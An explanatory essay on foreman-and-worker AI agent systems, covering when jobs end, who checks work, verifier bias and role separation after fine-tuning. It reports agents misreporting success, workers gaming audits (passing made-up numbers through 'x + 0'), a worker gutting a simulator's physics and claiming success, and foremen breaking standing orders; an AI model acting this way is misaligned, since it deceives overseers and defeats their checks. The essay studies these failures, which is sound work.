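On 200 questions from BrowseComp, the full system scored 92.0% and the version without rebuilding scored 89.5%, a difference of five questions that could be largely due to chance. The full system rebuilt its plan on 35 questions and got 27 of them right, but it probably would have got most of those right anyway, since the version without rebuilding got only five fewer right overall. Rebuilding also raised the average number of worker calls per question from 19.0 to 23.2, which comes to about 830 extra calls in total, or 166 for each additional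 right answer. Whether that is worthwhile depends on $V$ and $c$, as it does for a single round.

Deng and colleagues tested the system with only one model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, so it is unclear whether a stronger foreman would benefit as much. They also didn't test the resolved and open labels separately, or compare the three-way choice with a simpler one.

### Jobs that never end

Every rule that keeps a job open makes agents more likely to continue after the job is done. *Diagnosing with Insights* uses the term "termination miss" for an agent that has produced its final answer but goes on reasoning or calling tools. In Cemri and colleagues' catalogue, which covers mostly older models, agents failed to recognise a finished task twice as often as they stopped too early.

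Software faults can cause this failure too. Rehman and colleagues cite a system in which tasks repeated in a loop, so the step that should have combined their results never ran. In another, an agent signalled that the work was over but the program kept going.

A sceptical model can also reject finished work. Jason Liu tested a critic that read the whole record of each run before deciding whether the agent could stop. It allowed 18 unsupported endings in 66 runs, fewer than half as many as the controller, but it also rejected 21 of 66 jobs that were already complete. Making a critic stricter may only replace one error with the other. The program that checked evidence made neither error in these runs.

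A foreman shouldn't become more confident in an answer just because it has made many worker calls. HTN-Orchestrate averaged 21.0 worker calls when it answered correctly and 47.5 when it was wrong, probably because hard questions caused both the extra work and the errors. A long search that keeps failing to settle the question may be a reason to report that it is still open.

Developers therefore also need an upper limit on rounds or spending. But a limit can force a premature conclusion, as when ManagerWorker's foreman runs out of exploration rounds and has to write a plan despite remaining uncertainty. When HTN-Orchestrate's budget runs out, it instead returns the findings it can support and lists the requirements it hasn't met, so the user can decide whether to pay for more work.

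## Who checks the work

A rule that keeps a job open until the work is right depends on how well the work is checked. The worker can check its own work, the foreman can review the report, a separate verifier can examine the product, or a program can test it. These arrangements differ in what the checker sees and in which of the worker's mistakes the checker is likely to repeat. In the leap-day job, the worker's repair wrongly made the parser accept 29 February 1900.

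| Checker | What it sees | Errors it shares with the maker |
|---|---|---|
| The worker itself | Its brief, its own reasoning, the code and any tests it runs | Nearly all of them. If it didn't think of 1900 while writing the repair, it probably won't test 1900 either. |
| The foreman, reading the report | The brief, the worker's summary and sometimes the changed lines | Anything the brief left out or the report got wrong |
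| A separate verifier | The complaint, the calendar rule and the working parser | False beliefs and habits of reasoning, if it runs on the same model |
| A program | The parser's output on chosen dates | None of the worker's reasoning, unless the worker wrote the tests |

### What an acceptance is worth

Let $p$ be the share of work that is right, $s$ the share of right work that the checker accepts, and $f$ the share of wrong work that it accepts. The chance that a piece of accepted work is right is then

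$$\Pr[\text{right} \mid \text{accepted}] = \frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f}$$

Suppose a worker gets 60 of 100 tasks right and the checker accepts 95% of the right results, or 57. If it also accepts half of the 40 wrong results, it accepts 77 in all, and 74% of those are right. If it accepts only a tenth of the wrong results, it accepts 61, and 93% of those are right. Accepting every right result while still accepting half of the wrong ones would help much less, raising the share from 74% to only 75%. These percentages leave out the extra work of redoing right results that the checker rejects.

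In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured these quantities for ten agents that checked their own work on command-line tasks from TerminalBench 2.1. For each run, language models marked the point where the agent first had a complete solution and judged what the agent's own check concluded. The researchers then rebuilt that first complete solution and ran the benchmark's official test on it.

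The agents checked their work in 99.5% of runs. They passed 90% of the right solutions but detected only 61% of the wrong ones, so $f$ was a little under 0.4. Only 52% of the solutions they passed were right. These averages imply that roughly three in ten first solutions were right. If six in ten had been right, about 78% of the solutions passed by the same check would have been right. A worker's report that its solution is right is therefore least reliable on the hardest jobs, where a foreman most needs it.

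Self-checking can still improve the work. Agents' final solutions were correct 25 percentage points more often than their first ones, although the agents repaired only about half of the errors they detected. Luo and colleagues also trained three Qwen3.5 models on examples in which a stronger model took over their first solutions, then checked and repaired them. The training raised the share of jobs the models completed by 10 to 17 percentage points.

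### The foreman as reviewer

A foreman that reads only the worker's report has less information than the worker had. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) defines "false success" as a claim of completion that the state of the system contradicts. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in personal apps, false successes made up 75.8% of failures among agents that explicitly announce when they have finished. Models that judge these runs tend to miss false successes because they infer success from the agent's confident wording.

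*Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026) reports an extreme case in which an agent running on DeepSeek-V3.2 claimed success every time, but manual checks confirmed only 57% of the claims. If a foreman accepted all these claims, $s$ and $f$ would both equal 1 and the formula would reduce to $p$, so the review would add nothing.

ManagerWorker's review-only loop gave the foreman somewhat more to look at. GPT-5-mini attempted each bug in its own way. The Sonnet foreman read the changed lines and summaries of the worker's tool calls, then either approved the result or sent feedback for another attempt. Liu reports that this loop fixed 106 of 199 bugs (53%), while the unaided worker fixed 101 of 200 (51%).

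Before rounding, the difference is 2.8 points, which is too small to be reliable in a sample of this size. With two success rates near 50%, each from about 200 bugs, the standard error of the difference is about 5 points, so the true effect could be anything from a loss of about 7 points to a gain of about 13. If review had no effect, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would appear more than half the time. Liu also changed the loop's prompts between some batches of bugs. The last two batches used the same prompts, but the success rate fell from 63% to 36%, which Liu attributes to harder bugs.

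Liu concludes that a foreman's value lies in directing the work, not merely reviewing it. The full system's 18-bug lead over the review-only loop is better evidence for this, though chance could still produce a gap that large about one time in 13. The result also doesn't show that review is useless, because this foreman couldn't run the code and could only judge whether a change looked right.

### Comparing one report with another

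A foreman with several workers can also look for contradictions between their reports. The lying-scout experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026 tests this skill, since an agent has to make decisions from the reports of four scouts, one of which sometimes lies. Anthropic compared the models with two simple policies:

- "Trust everyone" averages all the reports and ignores the contradictions.
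- "Learn who lies" drops the liar's reports as soon as two other scouts have contradicted it.

Newer models closed more of the gap in accuracy between trusting the liar blindly and detecting it perfectly. When the scout lied often, accuracy on routes ranged from about 85% for Mythos 5 down to 62% for the Sonnet models. The agents received no warning about the liar, so the experiment measures whether a model becomes suspicious without prompting. A developer could add that warning to the foreman's prompt.

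The comparison works only because the scouts' reports overlap. Good briefs usually prevent overlap, since sending two workers to find the same fact duplicates work. In the leap-day job, no two investigators examined the same thing, so one investigator's report could not have contradicted a false report from another. To get this protection, a foreman has to duplicate some work on purpose, preferably on the facts that would change its decision. Agreement is also weaker evidence when the workers run on the same model, because they can make the same mistake and their matching reports will then look like confirmation.

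### Why a checker on the same model may accept more errors

A separate verifier with a fresh context doesn't see the worker's report or reasoning. But if it runs on the same model as the worker, it may have learned the same false fact. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when models judged other models' answers, they marked a wrong answer as correct if they would have given the same answer themselves. Judges therefore overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company or family.

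Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine sets of problems, from Sudoku to general knowledge. They measured verifier gain, the share of accepted solutions that are right minus the share of all solutions that are right. In the example above, the gain is 14 points when $f$ is 0.5 and 33 points when $f$ is 0.1. Gains were smallest when a model checked its own solutions and largest when it checked those of a model from another family. Checkers accepted more wrong solutions when the maker's solutions were more similar to their own.

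Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept their own wrong solutions. Lu and colleagues suggest this is because strong reasoning models already check themselves while they work, as Qwen3 models did in 96% of their outputs. The remaining errors are then the ones the model can't recognise, so a second check by the same model finds few of them. The type of problem also mattered. A finished Sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, but checking a fact from memory takes the same knowledge as stating it.

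*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest measured effect. Six small open models answered questions about medical images, and each then judged its own answers in a fresh context. On average, they accepted 71% of their wrong answers. The researchers also had every model judge wrong answers from all six, without telling it which model had written each one. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, they found that the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the judge had written it.

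If a judge accepts half of other models' errors, these odds ratios mean that it accepts about 70% to 90% of its own. In the earlier example, the share of accepted work that is right would fall from 74% to between 61% and 67%, compared with 60% with no check.

Hiding the original answer and asking the model to solve the problem again didn't help much, because 79% of the time it repeated the error or gave a compatible answer. Jin and colleagues got somewhat better results with a narrower question. They had the model identify the smallest visible difference between its answer and a rival answer, then look for that feature without seeing either answer. This caught 24% of the wrong acceptances but also overturned 12% of the right ones. In the leap-day job, the verifier would similarly run the parser on 29 February 1900 and record the result, instead of being asked whether the repair looks correct.

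Small models reading medical images may be much worse judges than a current large model reading code. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) also gives some evidence against a general bias among judges towards their own model family, as it found no significant preference in any of the three families it tested. But the study compared judges' scores for answer quality, and a judge can score its own family's answers fairly and still miss the errors it shares with them.

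### A fresh session or a different model

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared these remedies on more realistic work. Claude Opus 4.6 had written 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. On a measure that combines finding real errors with avoiding false alarms, Opus scored 28.6% when it reviewed them in a fresh session and 27.1% in the session that had produced them. The difference was not statistically significant, so a clean context may help a reviewer less than Yan's advice about coding agents suggests.

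Using a different model for one of the two reviews made a larger difference. One review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two fresh reviews by Opus found 42.7%. But the mixed pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from the two models being different. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than Opus reviewing its own work.

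The data also have a serious weakness. Song excluded one set of same-session reviews because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had saved them, and the remaining reviews by Opus have no raw output to check. Using two capable models is still a sensible default for a developer who can run two reviews, but a weak reviewer from another company is not a good substitute for a strong one.

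### Anthropic's evaluator

Anthropic added an evaluator to its harness for long coding jobs. The evaluator ran on Claude, as did the planner and the generator that wrote the code. Anthropic had found that agents confidently praised their own work even when it was plainly mediocre. The separate evaluator was still lenient, but making it strict was much easier than making the generator critical of its own work.

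At first, the evaluator was a poor tester. It found real problems, then decided they weren't serious and approved the work anyway. It also tried only the obvious features. Anthropic made it stricter in several ways:

- The evaluator judged each stage against the criteria it had agreed with the generator beforehand.
- The evaluator clicked through the running program in a browser, as a user would, and also tested the database and the interfaces behind it.
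- It graded product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality separately, and a score below the threshold on any one of them failed that stage of the work.
- The developer read its logs, looked for verdicts he disagreed with and rewrote its prompt, over several rounds.

ODSA's verifier was strict because it was instructed to assume that the solution was wrong. Anthropic's evaluator needed more than that instruction, because a program with dozens of features can be partly right, and somebody has to decide which faults matter.

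In a later test, the harness built a music production program from a one-sentence request. The evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the instruments and effects had no proper controls. On its next pass, it found that the record button switched on and off but captured no sound. The generator had not made these features work, though the program would have looked finished in a screenshot. The evaluator couldn't hear the music it was supposed to judge, and in the earlier game-making program it had missed small layout faults and bugs in deeply nested features.

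Building the music program took about four hours and $124 in model use, and the generator accounted for most of the time. The earlier version had graded every stage and cost more than 20 times as much as a single agent. With the newer Opus 4.6, Anthropic moved the evaluation to the end of the build and concluded that an evaluator is unnecessary overhead on jobs the generator can handle reliably alone.

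Under the acceptance formula, an evaluator can reject more right work than wrong work when most of the work is already right. Suppose 97% of the work is right, and the evaluator accepts 95% of right work and 10% of wrong work. Out of 1,000 pieces, it catches 27 of the 30 wrong ones but also sends back about 49 right ones. That may still be worthwhile for payments or medical records, but probably not for a draft web page. Cursor removed its judge partly for a similar reason, as its agents seemed good enough at finishing their work.

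### Tests that agents write

Test suites don't depend on the worker's reasoning, but other agents increasingly write them. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the instructions for 222 tasks and had them write a program to check any proposed solution. The researchers then ran these programs on almost 5,000 hidden solutions, some right and some wrong, including deliberate attempts to cheat.

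Unlike the lenient verifiers described above, the programs were strict. They rejected 79% to 96% of the wrong solutions, depending on the model, but accepted only 21% to 70% of the right ones. GPT-6 Astra did best overall, accepting 67% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. If 60% of a worker's solutions were right, about 95% of those that passed Astra's checks would be right. But the worker would have to redo a third of its correct work, and a loop that runs until such a check passes may never end.

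In one banking task, the agent wrote a checking program with a list of permitted actions that left out a harmless query the task allowed. The program rejected all nine correct solutions. The agent had tested it on its own solution, but that solution didn't use the query, so the test missed the mistake. Programs that rejected every solution accounted for most of the wrong rejections. Such a program catches every error but is useless, and a developer can detect the problem by running it on a single solution known to be correct.

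Tests written by people can also be wrong. Yin and colleagues began with 267 tasks from established benchmarks and discarded 45 because the benchmarks' checks were faulty. In 35 of those 45, the software counted skipped tests as passed.

### Audits by code in DREAMS

A program can also audit a report without testing the product. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) use such audits in *DREAMS*, a system that calculates properties of materials from the behaviour of their electrons. The foreman gives each step of its plan to one worker and names the tool the worker must use. If the step ends in a report, the foreman also lists the quantities the report must contain.

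When the worker finishes, the harness checks its record for whether the worker called that tool. For a report, it also checks that every required quantity appears and matches the stored output file the report cites. If a quantity is missing or different, the harness deletes the report, and the worker is told what failed and repeats the step. These checks don't rely on a model's judgement, so confident wording can't influence them. They would catch a worker that reported a test it never ran or a number it made up.

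Workers found a way around simpler versions of these checks. During development, one passed an unsupported number through the calculation $x + 0$. This produced a properly recorded result with the same value, so the number matched its source. In a later run, a worker tried the same thing by multiplying a number by 1. By then Wang and colleagues had added model judges to check whether each calculation and setting made sense, and a judge rejected the attempt.

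The strongest argument for auditing steps comes from a run without any of these safeguards. On a difficult problem about carbon monoxide on platinum, the system came within 0.2% of a human expert's answer, although only 81% of its essential steps had succeeded. Some of its errors cancelled out by chance, so a check of the final number alone would have missed them. With all the safeguards on, every essential step succeeded and the answer was within 0.1%, but the system used about 13 times as many input tokens. It also had to repeat its final calculations because nobody had tested one of the settings, which turned out to be adequate.

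An audit that compares reports with files can't detect an error in the files themselves. If a worker calls the right tool with unsuitable settings and copies the result accurately, both code checks pass. They also pass if the foreman lists the wrong quantities, or if the worker draws a false conclusion from correct numbers. Wang and colleagues added the judges to catch some of these errors, but they accept that even the full set of safeguards doesn't establish that a result is physically correct. In the leap-day job, an audit could confirm that the fixing worker had run the tests and that its report matched the log, but the parser would still have accepted 29 February 1900 because no test included that date.

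## Whether the roles stay separate after fine-tuning

A harness can audit what a worker did and take tools away from a foreman, but it has less control over habits a model learns in training. A foreman trained for its role may learn to delegate the work, or to do everything itself because that scores better.

No published experiment appears to have fine-tuned a foreman and a worker and then measured whether each stays in its role, so the evidence is indirect. Two studies measured this in fine-tuned agents with roles similar to foreman and worker. Another trained one model for both roles and counted the foreman's actions, but not how often workers went beyond their instructions. Many studies of trained roles report only task scores, which can rise while the roles merge.

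### Measuring separation

Suppose a developer has trained one model as the foreman for the leap-day job and another as the worker. Three measurements would show whether the roles have stayed apart:

- **Takeover** is the share of runs in which the foreman does a worker's task, for instance by correcting the faulty function itself.
- **Overreach** is the share of tasks in which a worker exceeds its brief or declares the whole job done. The fixing worker would overreach if it also rewrote the renewals module, or reported that the customer's complaint was resolved when it had only run the tests.
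- **A swap** runs each model in the other's role, with the prompts and tools of that role.

If the swapped models behave as their new prompts require, the prompts and tools are keeping the roles separate, and the weights matter little. If the former foreman keeps writing briefs when its prompt tells it to edit a function, training has put the role into its weights. A lower task score after the swap doesn't show which is the case, because a model can keep to an unfamiliar role and perform it badly. When both roles use the same weights, only the prompts can be swapped.

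*ExRole* (2026) swapped agents between roles on MuSiQue questions, so that every agent played every role in the early, middle and late phases of a job. It tested 18 arrangements with 200 questions each. It compared the agents' mixes of actions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The divergence was about 0.005 between agents in the same role and about 0.27 between roles, so behaviour depended far more on the role than on which agent held it. For two models that training has pushed towards different roles, behaviour could instead depend more on the model than on the role.

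### Fine-tuned officers in ChatDev

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) came closest to directly testing whether the roles stay separate after fine-tuning, in *Improving Role Consistency in Multi-Agent Collaboration via Quantitative Role Clarity*. They fine-tuned the agents playing the chief executive and the chief product officer in ChatDev, a simulated software company. Neither agent is a full foreman, because ChatDev fixes the order of work in advance.

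The researchers collected conversations between the agents and kept those that ended with the correct closing marker, which they took as a sign that nobody had overstepped. They trained low-rank adapters on these conversations and added a second training goal, role clarity. To calculate it, they turn each agent's behaviour and each role description into a vector. If $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between agent $i$'s behaviour and role $j$'s description, then

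$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}/\tau}}, \qquad C = \frac{1}{1 + \lVert P - I \rVert_F}$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the share of agent $i$'s behaviour that the method assigns to role $j$, $\tau$ controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect the shares, and $P$ is the table of all the shares. $I$ is the same table for agents that keep perfectly to their roles. The norm is the square root of the summed squared differences between the two tables. With two agents that each match their own role at 90%, the norm is 0.2 and the clarity score $C$ is 0.83. If each matches both roles equally, $C$ is 0.5.

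With Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuning cut the overstepping rate from 46.4% to 8.4% and raised clarity from 0.53 to 0.91. With Llama-3.1-8B, overstepping fell from 43.4% to 0.2% and clarity rose from 0.50 to 0.85. Some of the gain in clarity is expected because the training optimized that score directly, so the overstepping rates are better evidence that the agents changed. But the task score rose by only 1.4 points with Qwen and 5.9 with Llama, so much of the overstepping may have done little harm.

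Yang, Li and colleagues tested role fine-tuning again in *Mind Your Own Role* (October 2026). They trained the agents on data from one set of programming tasks and tested them on 1,200 tasks from another. They count an agent as overstepping when it does something that another role's instructions cover, such as a code reviewer changing the code. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which an agent overstepped at least once.

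| Method | ChatDev, Qwen2.5-7B | MetaGPT, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original system | 42.67 | 25.33 |
| Examples added to the prompt | 25.92 | 18.75 |
| A judge rejects overstepping replies | 15.25 | 15.33 |
| Fine-tuning | 11.50 | 19.33 |
| Activation steering | 7.75 | 7.83 |

Fine-tuning reduced the number of tasks with overstepping by almost three-quarters in ChatDev but by less than a quarter in MetaGPT, where adding examples to the prompt worked slightly better. The two systems were tested with different models, so the results don't show whether the system or the model made fine-tuning less effective in MetaGPT.

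Activation steering is Yang and colleagues' own method, so they had more reason to tune it well. It changes the model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text, and leaves the weights unchanged. The researchers run the same tasks with and without the role instruction and average the difference in activations, which gives a direction $v$. A small detector estimates the probability $p$ that the agent is overstepping its role, and at every token the harness replaces the activation $h$ with $h + \alpha p v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Because the method strengthens an effect that the role instruction already has, its success suggests that these models represent their roles, but that the representation influences their behavior too weakly.

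In ChatDev, tasks with overstepping had quality scores 20.75% lower than other tasks and took 86.24% longer. Hard tasks could cause both the overstepping and the poor results. But steering also raised quality by 10% to 11%, so at least some of the harm probably comes from the overstepping itself. These results may overstate the problem for current systems, because larger models overstepped less often and the largest one reported had 14 billion weights, which is small by today's standards.

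### The single-agent-training hypothesis

Liu blames the foremen's false "already fixed" claims on training that teaches models to work as single agents, and explains workers' behavior the same way. A foreman has to reason without acting, and a worker has to act without rethinking the whole job. Each role uses only half of what the model has learned, and Liu says both tend to go back to doing the reasoning and the acting together.

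Liu observed foremen jumping to conclusions and workers drifting from their plans, but mostly didn't count how often. The claim about the cause is untested, because Liu neither trained a model nor compared models with different training. A weak worker may instead exceed its instructions because it misunderstands them. GPT-5-mini's behavior also fits the hypothesis badly. It often answered a broad instruction with a plan and read nothing, whereas a model trained to do the whole job alone should have opened the files. Liu attributes this to a habit of answering vague requests helpfully, which sounds more like a result of training for conversation than of training as an agent.

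Liu proposes training foremen on records of delegation, code reviews and technical specifications. Workers would learn from instructions paired with records of how they were carried out, with a reward for staying on task. Models would also learn when to explore freely and when to follow orders exactly, which is currently set by ManagerWorker's harness. A fair test would be to train one copy of a model on single-agent records and another on role records, then compare takeover and overreach under the same prompts.

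### A model trained on teams of its own copies

Lee, Xu and colleagues provide part of that test in *Recursive Self-Improvement Through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (2026). They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on records of teams in which copies of the model played every role. The teams worked on research projects that involve programming, such as building a trading signal and testing it on past prices.

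For each of eight tasks, the model first searched for a good workflow, a text that lists the workers' roles and instructions, what each worker must report, and the order of the calls. It ran one workflow, compared the result with its best so far, and used its own feedback to write the next. It then ran the best workflow 18 times and ranked the results itself. The researchers kept up to 15 runs per task, 119 in all.

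In these teacher runs, the foreman also received standing orders. It had to use a real worker for each role ("Simulating a role in your own turn does not count") and was not to write analysis code. If a worker's result failed a check, the foreman had to send the task back with a narrower brief instead of repairing the result itself. In 19 of the 114 teacher runs that the researchers audited, the foreman edited a worker's code despite these orders.

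Before training, Lee and colleagues removed the workflow and the standing orders from the foreman's prompt, so the model learned from examples in which a foreman received only the task and began to delegate. They left the workers' briefs unchanged. They trained the same weights on records of both roles, using a single adapter that they then merged into the model. They repeated the whole cycle starting from the trained model.

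The next table shows how the models behaved with only the task in the prompt, in ten runs on each of 11 tasks.

| Runs, out of 110, in which | Untrained | One cycle | Two cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| The foreman delegated | 1 | 48 | 87 |
| A worker read code written by another worker | 1 | 42 | 83 |
| A worker revised another worker's code | 0 | 10 | 39 |
| The foreman edited a worker's code | 1 | 14 | 12 |

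The untrained model worked alone in 109 runs, and the twice-trained model did so in 23. When the foreman delegated, it edited a worker's code in 29% of runs after one training cycle and 14% after two.

In another comparison, the untrained and once-trained models both received a general order to choose three to six specialist roles, delegate to them and send faulty work back. Both delegated in all 110 runs, but the untrained foreman edited a worker's code in 32 runs and the trained one in 13. The tasks, prompts and random seeds matched, so this is the clearest evidence that fine-tuning can strengthen a role boundary.

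The result is mixed for Liu's hypothesis. Before fine-tuning, the model almost never delegated unprompted, which fits the idea that models default to working alone. But it delegated every time it was told to, so its earlier training had not removed its ability to delegate.

The audit covers only part of role separation. It counts a foreman's changes to code a worker wrote, but not new code the foreman writes itself. It also misses changes made through shell commands, and it doesn't measure whether workers exceeded their briefs.

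Separate roles don't guarantee sound work either. In one run, a simulated robot failed to push an object and pull a lever, so the trained foreman asked a worker to revise the simulator. The worker removed the physical forces, moved the objects straight towards their goals and reported success. The foreman had delegated properly, and its result was preferred to the untrained model's in five of six judgements.

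### What the training did for scores

Lee and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 compare the results of trained and untrained models. On three tasks left out of training, the judges preferred the trained model 53.9% of the time after one training cycle and 69.9% after two. Over all 11 tasks, the model trained for one cycle won 62.4% of judgements when neither model was told to delegate, but only 53.5% when both were. Much of its advantage therefore seems to come from delegating without being told.

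On public benchmarks, where no prompt asked for a team, the changes were mostly small.

| Benchmark | Untrained | One cycle | Two cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench (% solved) | 28.8 | 30.4 | 31.7 |
| MLR-Bench (score out of 10) | 1.58 | 1.80 | 2.40 |
| AstaBench, hard tasks (share of checklist met) | 0.053 | 0.055 | 0.067 |
| DSBench (normalised score) | 0.473 | 0.465 | 0.482 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (% solved) | 37.5 | 35.3 | 35.2 |
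| SWE-bench Verified (% solved) | 62.6 | 61.8 | 61.1 |

The first four benchmarks test research and data analysis. Scores fell slightly on the last two, which test command-line work and bug fixing. The largest gain was on MLR-Bench, where an agent has to propose an idea, run experiments and write a paper. The twice-trained model finished 50 of 60 papers, compared with 31 for the untrained model, but its finished papers scored lower on average (2.88 versus 3.07).

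No model called a worker in any of the MLR-Bench runs, although the delegation tool was available. Delegation therefore can't explain the gain there, and the habit of delegating didn't carry over to this other kind of research task. Eight of the 11 tasks in the behaviour test were also training tasks, so the 87 runs with delegation may overstate how well the model learned its role in general.

### Lazy agents

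Lee and colleagues trained their model to imitate selected team runs. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, can gradually eliminate a role, because it may reward a final answer even when one agent contributed nothing to it.

ReMA, a 2025 system for mathematical problems, has a foreman called the "meta-thinking agent", which plans and monitors, and a worker called the "reasoning agent", which carries out the steps. The two agents take turns, share weights and differ only in their prompts. ReMA scores the final answer and applies that score to every turn.

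Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found that ReMA's trained worker often returned a blank response or copied or summarised what the foreman had written. They measured each agent's influence by blocking the model's attention to one step and recording how much the probabilities for the next step changed. Both agents had substantial influence before training, but during training the worker's influence approached zero while the foreman's grew.

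The outcome resembles the serial collapse that Moonshot AI guards against, except that in ReMA the worker still takes its turns. The number of delegations would look normal even if the foreman solved the problem alone, so measuring takeover requires checking whether the workers' reports affect the result.

Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to the training objective. ReMA divides each run's contribution by its number of turns, so that long runs don't dominate. If $Z_t$ is the push that turn $t$ would otherwise give to the weights, and $T$ is the number of turns, the actual push is

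$$g_t = \frac{Z_t}{T}$$

Suppose two runs start the same way and both reach the right answer, one in two turns and the other in six. If $Z_t$ is equal, each turn in the short run contributes three times as much to the weight update. Early in training, runs with a lazy worker had fewer turns, so the objective favoured them.

This argument holds for successful runs. Among failed runs, Zhang and colleagues' formula gives the shorter one the larger penalty, although they claim the opposite. Failures should therefore discourage short runs, and the net effect depends on the mix of successes and failures. The division is only part of the cause, because removing it reduced the laziness without ending it.

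Their remedy, Dr. MAMR, drops the division by turns. It also adds a reward for steps that influence what follows, averaged over similar steps in different runs so that the reward doesn't depend on one choice of words. Finally, it lets the worker discard its earlier output and start again, and rewards this if it makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on seven mathematics tests.

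| System | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Foreman and worker, prompted only | 50.24 | 55.41 |
| Single agent, trained | 55.08 | 58.05 |
| ReMA | 51.97 | 57.24 |
| Dr. MAMR | 58.43 | 62.49 |

ReMA did worse than a trained single agent, and Dr. MAMR did better than both. A prompt that discouraged trivial replies had raised ReMA's score only slightly, from 74.4% to 75.6% on MATH500, one of the tests. With the smaller model, ReMA's average reward fell to zero and its training collapsed after 150 steps, while Dr. MAMR's training stayed stable.

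Each change seems to help. With the smaller model, Dr. MAMR's score on OlympiadBench fell from 52.34% to 50.58% without restarts, to 47.85% with the division restored, and to 45.31% without the influence reward. But the trained single agent had no restart option, so comparing it with Dr. MAMR doesn't isolate the value of having two roles.

Under Dr. MAMR, the worker's influence rose steadily. This shows that the worker was contributing, but not that it kept to its role, because a worker that ignored the plan and took over the job would also have a lot of influence.

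### Shared weights, adapters and separate models

If one set of weights serves both roles, training for one can interfere with the other. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) used Qwen3-8B to compare one adapter shared by two roles, a searcher and a generator, with a separate adapter for each. The shared adapter did slightly better early in training, but the separate adapters then overtook it by a widening margin. The paper suggests that training for each role first helps the other, then interferes with it as the roles specialise. It infers this specialisation from answer accuracy.

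Han, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *MoRAgent*, gave separate groups of adapters to three roles. A reasoner analyses the request and decides what happens next, an executor chooses the tool call, and a summarizer writes the reply to the user. The reasoner has some of a foreman's duties, because it decides whether the job needs another tool call or is over. For an input $u$ and the original weights $W_0$, the output of an adapted layer is

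$$h = W_0u + \Delta h_r + \Delta h_e + \Delta h_s$$

where the last three terms come from the reasoner's, executor's and summarizer's adapters. A fixed rule ensures that only one of the three is active for any token.

This separates the roles' trained weights completely, but it doesn't control what each role writes. A reasoner could still work out the final answer and leave the executor nothing useful to do. The executor also receives the whole record of the job, so it has no separate brief to exceed. On StableToolBench, a test of tool use, Han and colleagues report gains in pass rate of 40.6% for a Llama model with a billion weights and 14.2% for Phi-3.5-mini. These figures measure task success, not whether each role did only its own part.

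With separate models, a developer can freeze the workers and train only the foreman, as Moonshot did. Training then can't make a worker lazy, but the foreman can still learn to ignore it, and the worker keeps any existing tendency to overreach.

| Arrangement | Study | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Shared weights, trained on team records | Lee and colleagues | Task scores, delegation and the foreman's edits |
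| Shared weights, rewarded for the final answer | Zhang and colleagues on ReMA | Task scores and each agent's influence |
| Separate adapters | *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* | Answer accuracy |
| Separate adapters and a fixed rule | Han and colleagues | Task scores |
| Separate models, both trained | Hong and colleagues | Rewards and task scores |
| Separate foreman, frozen workers | Kimi K2.5 | Task scores, speed and use of parallel workers |

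None of these comparisons shows which arrangement best keeps the roles separate. The accuracy results slightly favour separate weights when training runs long enough. The most detailed behavioural evidence comes from systems with shared weights, where one method strengthened the foreman's role and another left the worker with nothing to do.

### Unfamiliar partners

A developer who replaces one model in a trained pair also needs to know whether the other still does its job. It may not, since the Conductor did no better with a new pool of workers than the best of those workers did alone.

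Lee and colleagues got a more encouraging result with plans. When the untrained model carried out workflows written by the once-trained model, the judges preferred the results to those from the untrained model's own workflows 64% of the time. The trained model's plans therefore helped a team with different weights. But when both models carried out the trained model's workflows, the untrained one won only 29% of judgements, which suggests that much of the benefit of training came from better execution.

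No one appears to have tested the reverse case, a trained worker with a new foreman. Suppose the leap-day worker had trained with a foreman that always left century years out of its briefs. The worker might learn to add the century-year test without being asked, which would look like overreach but would make the result correct. With a more careful foreman, the same habit could lead the worker to change things the foreman had deliberately left alone.
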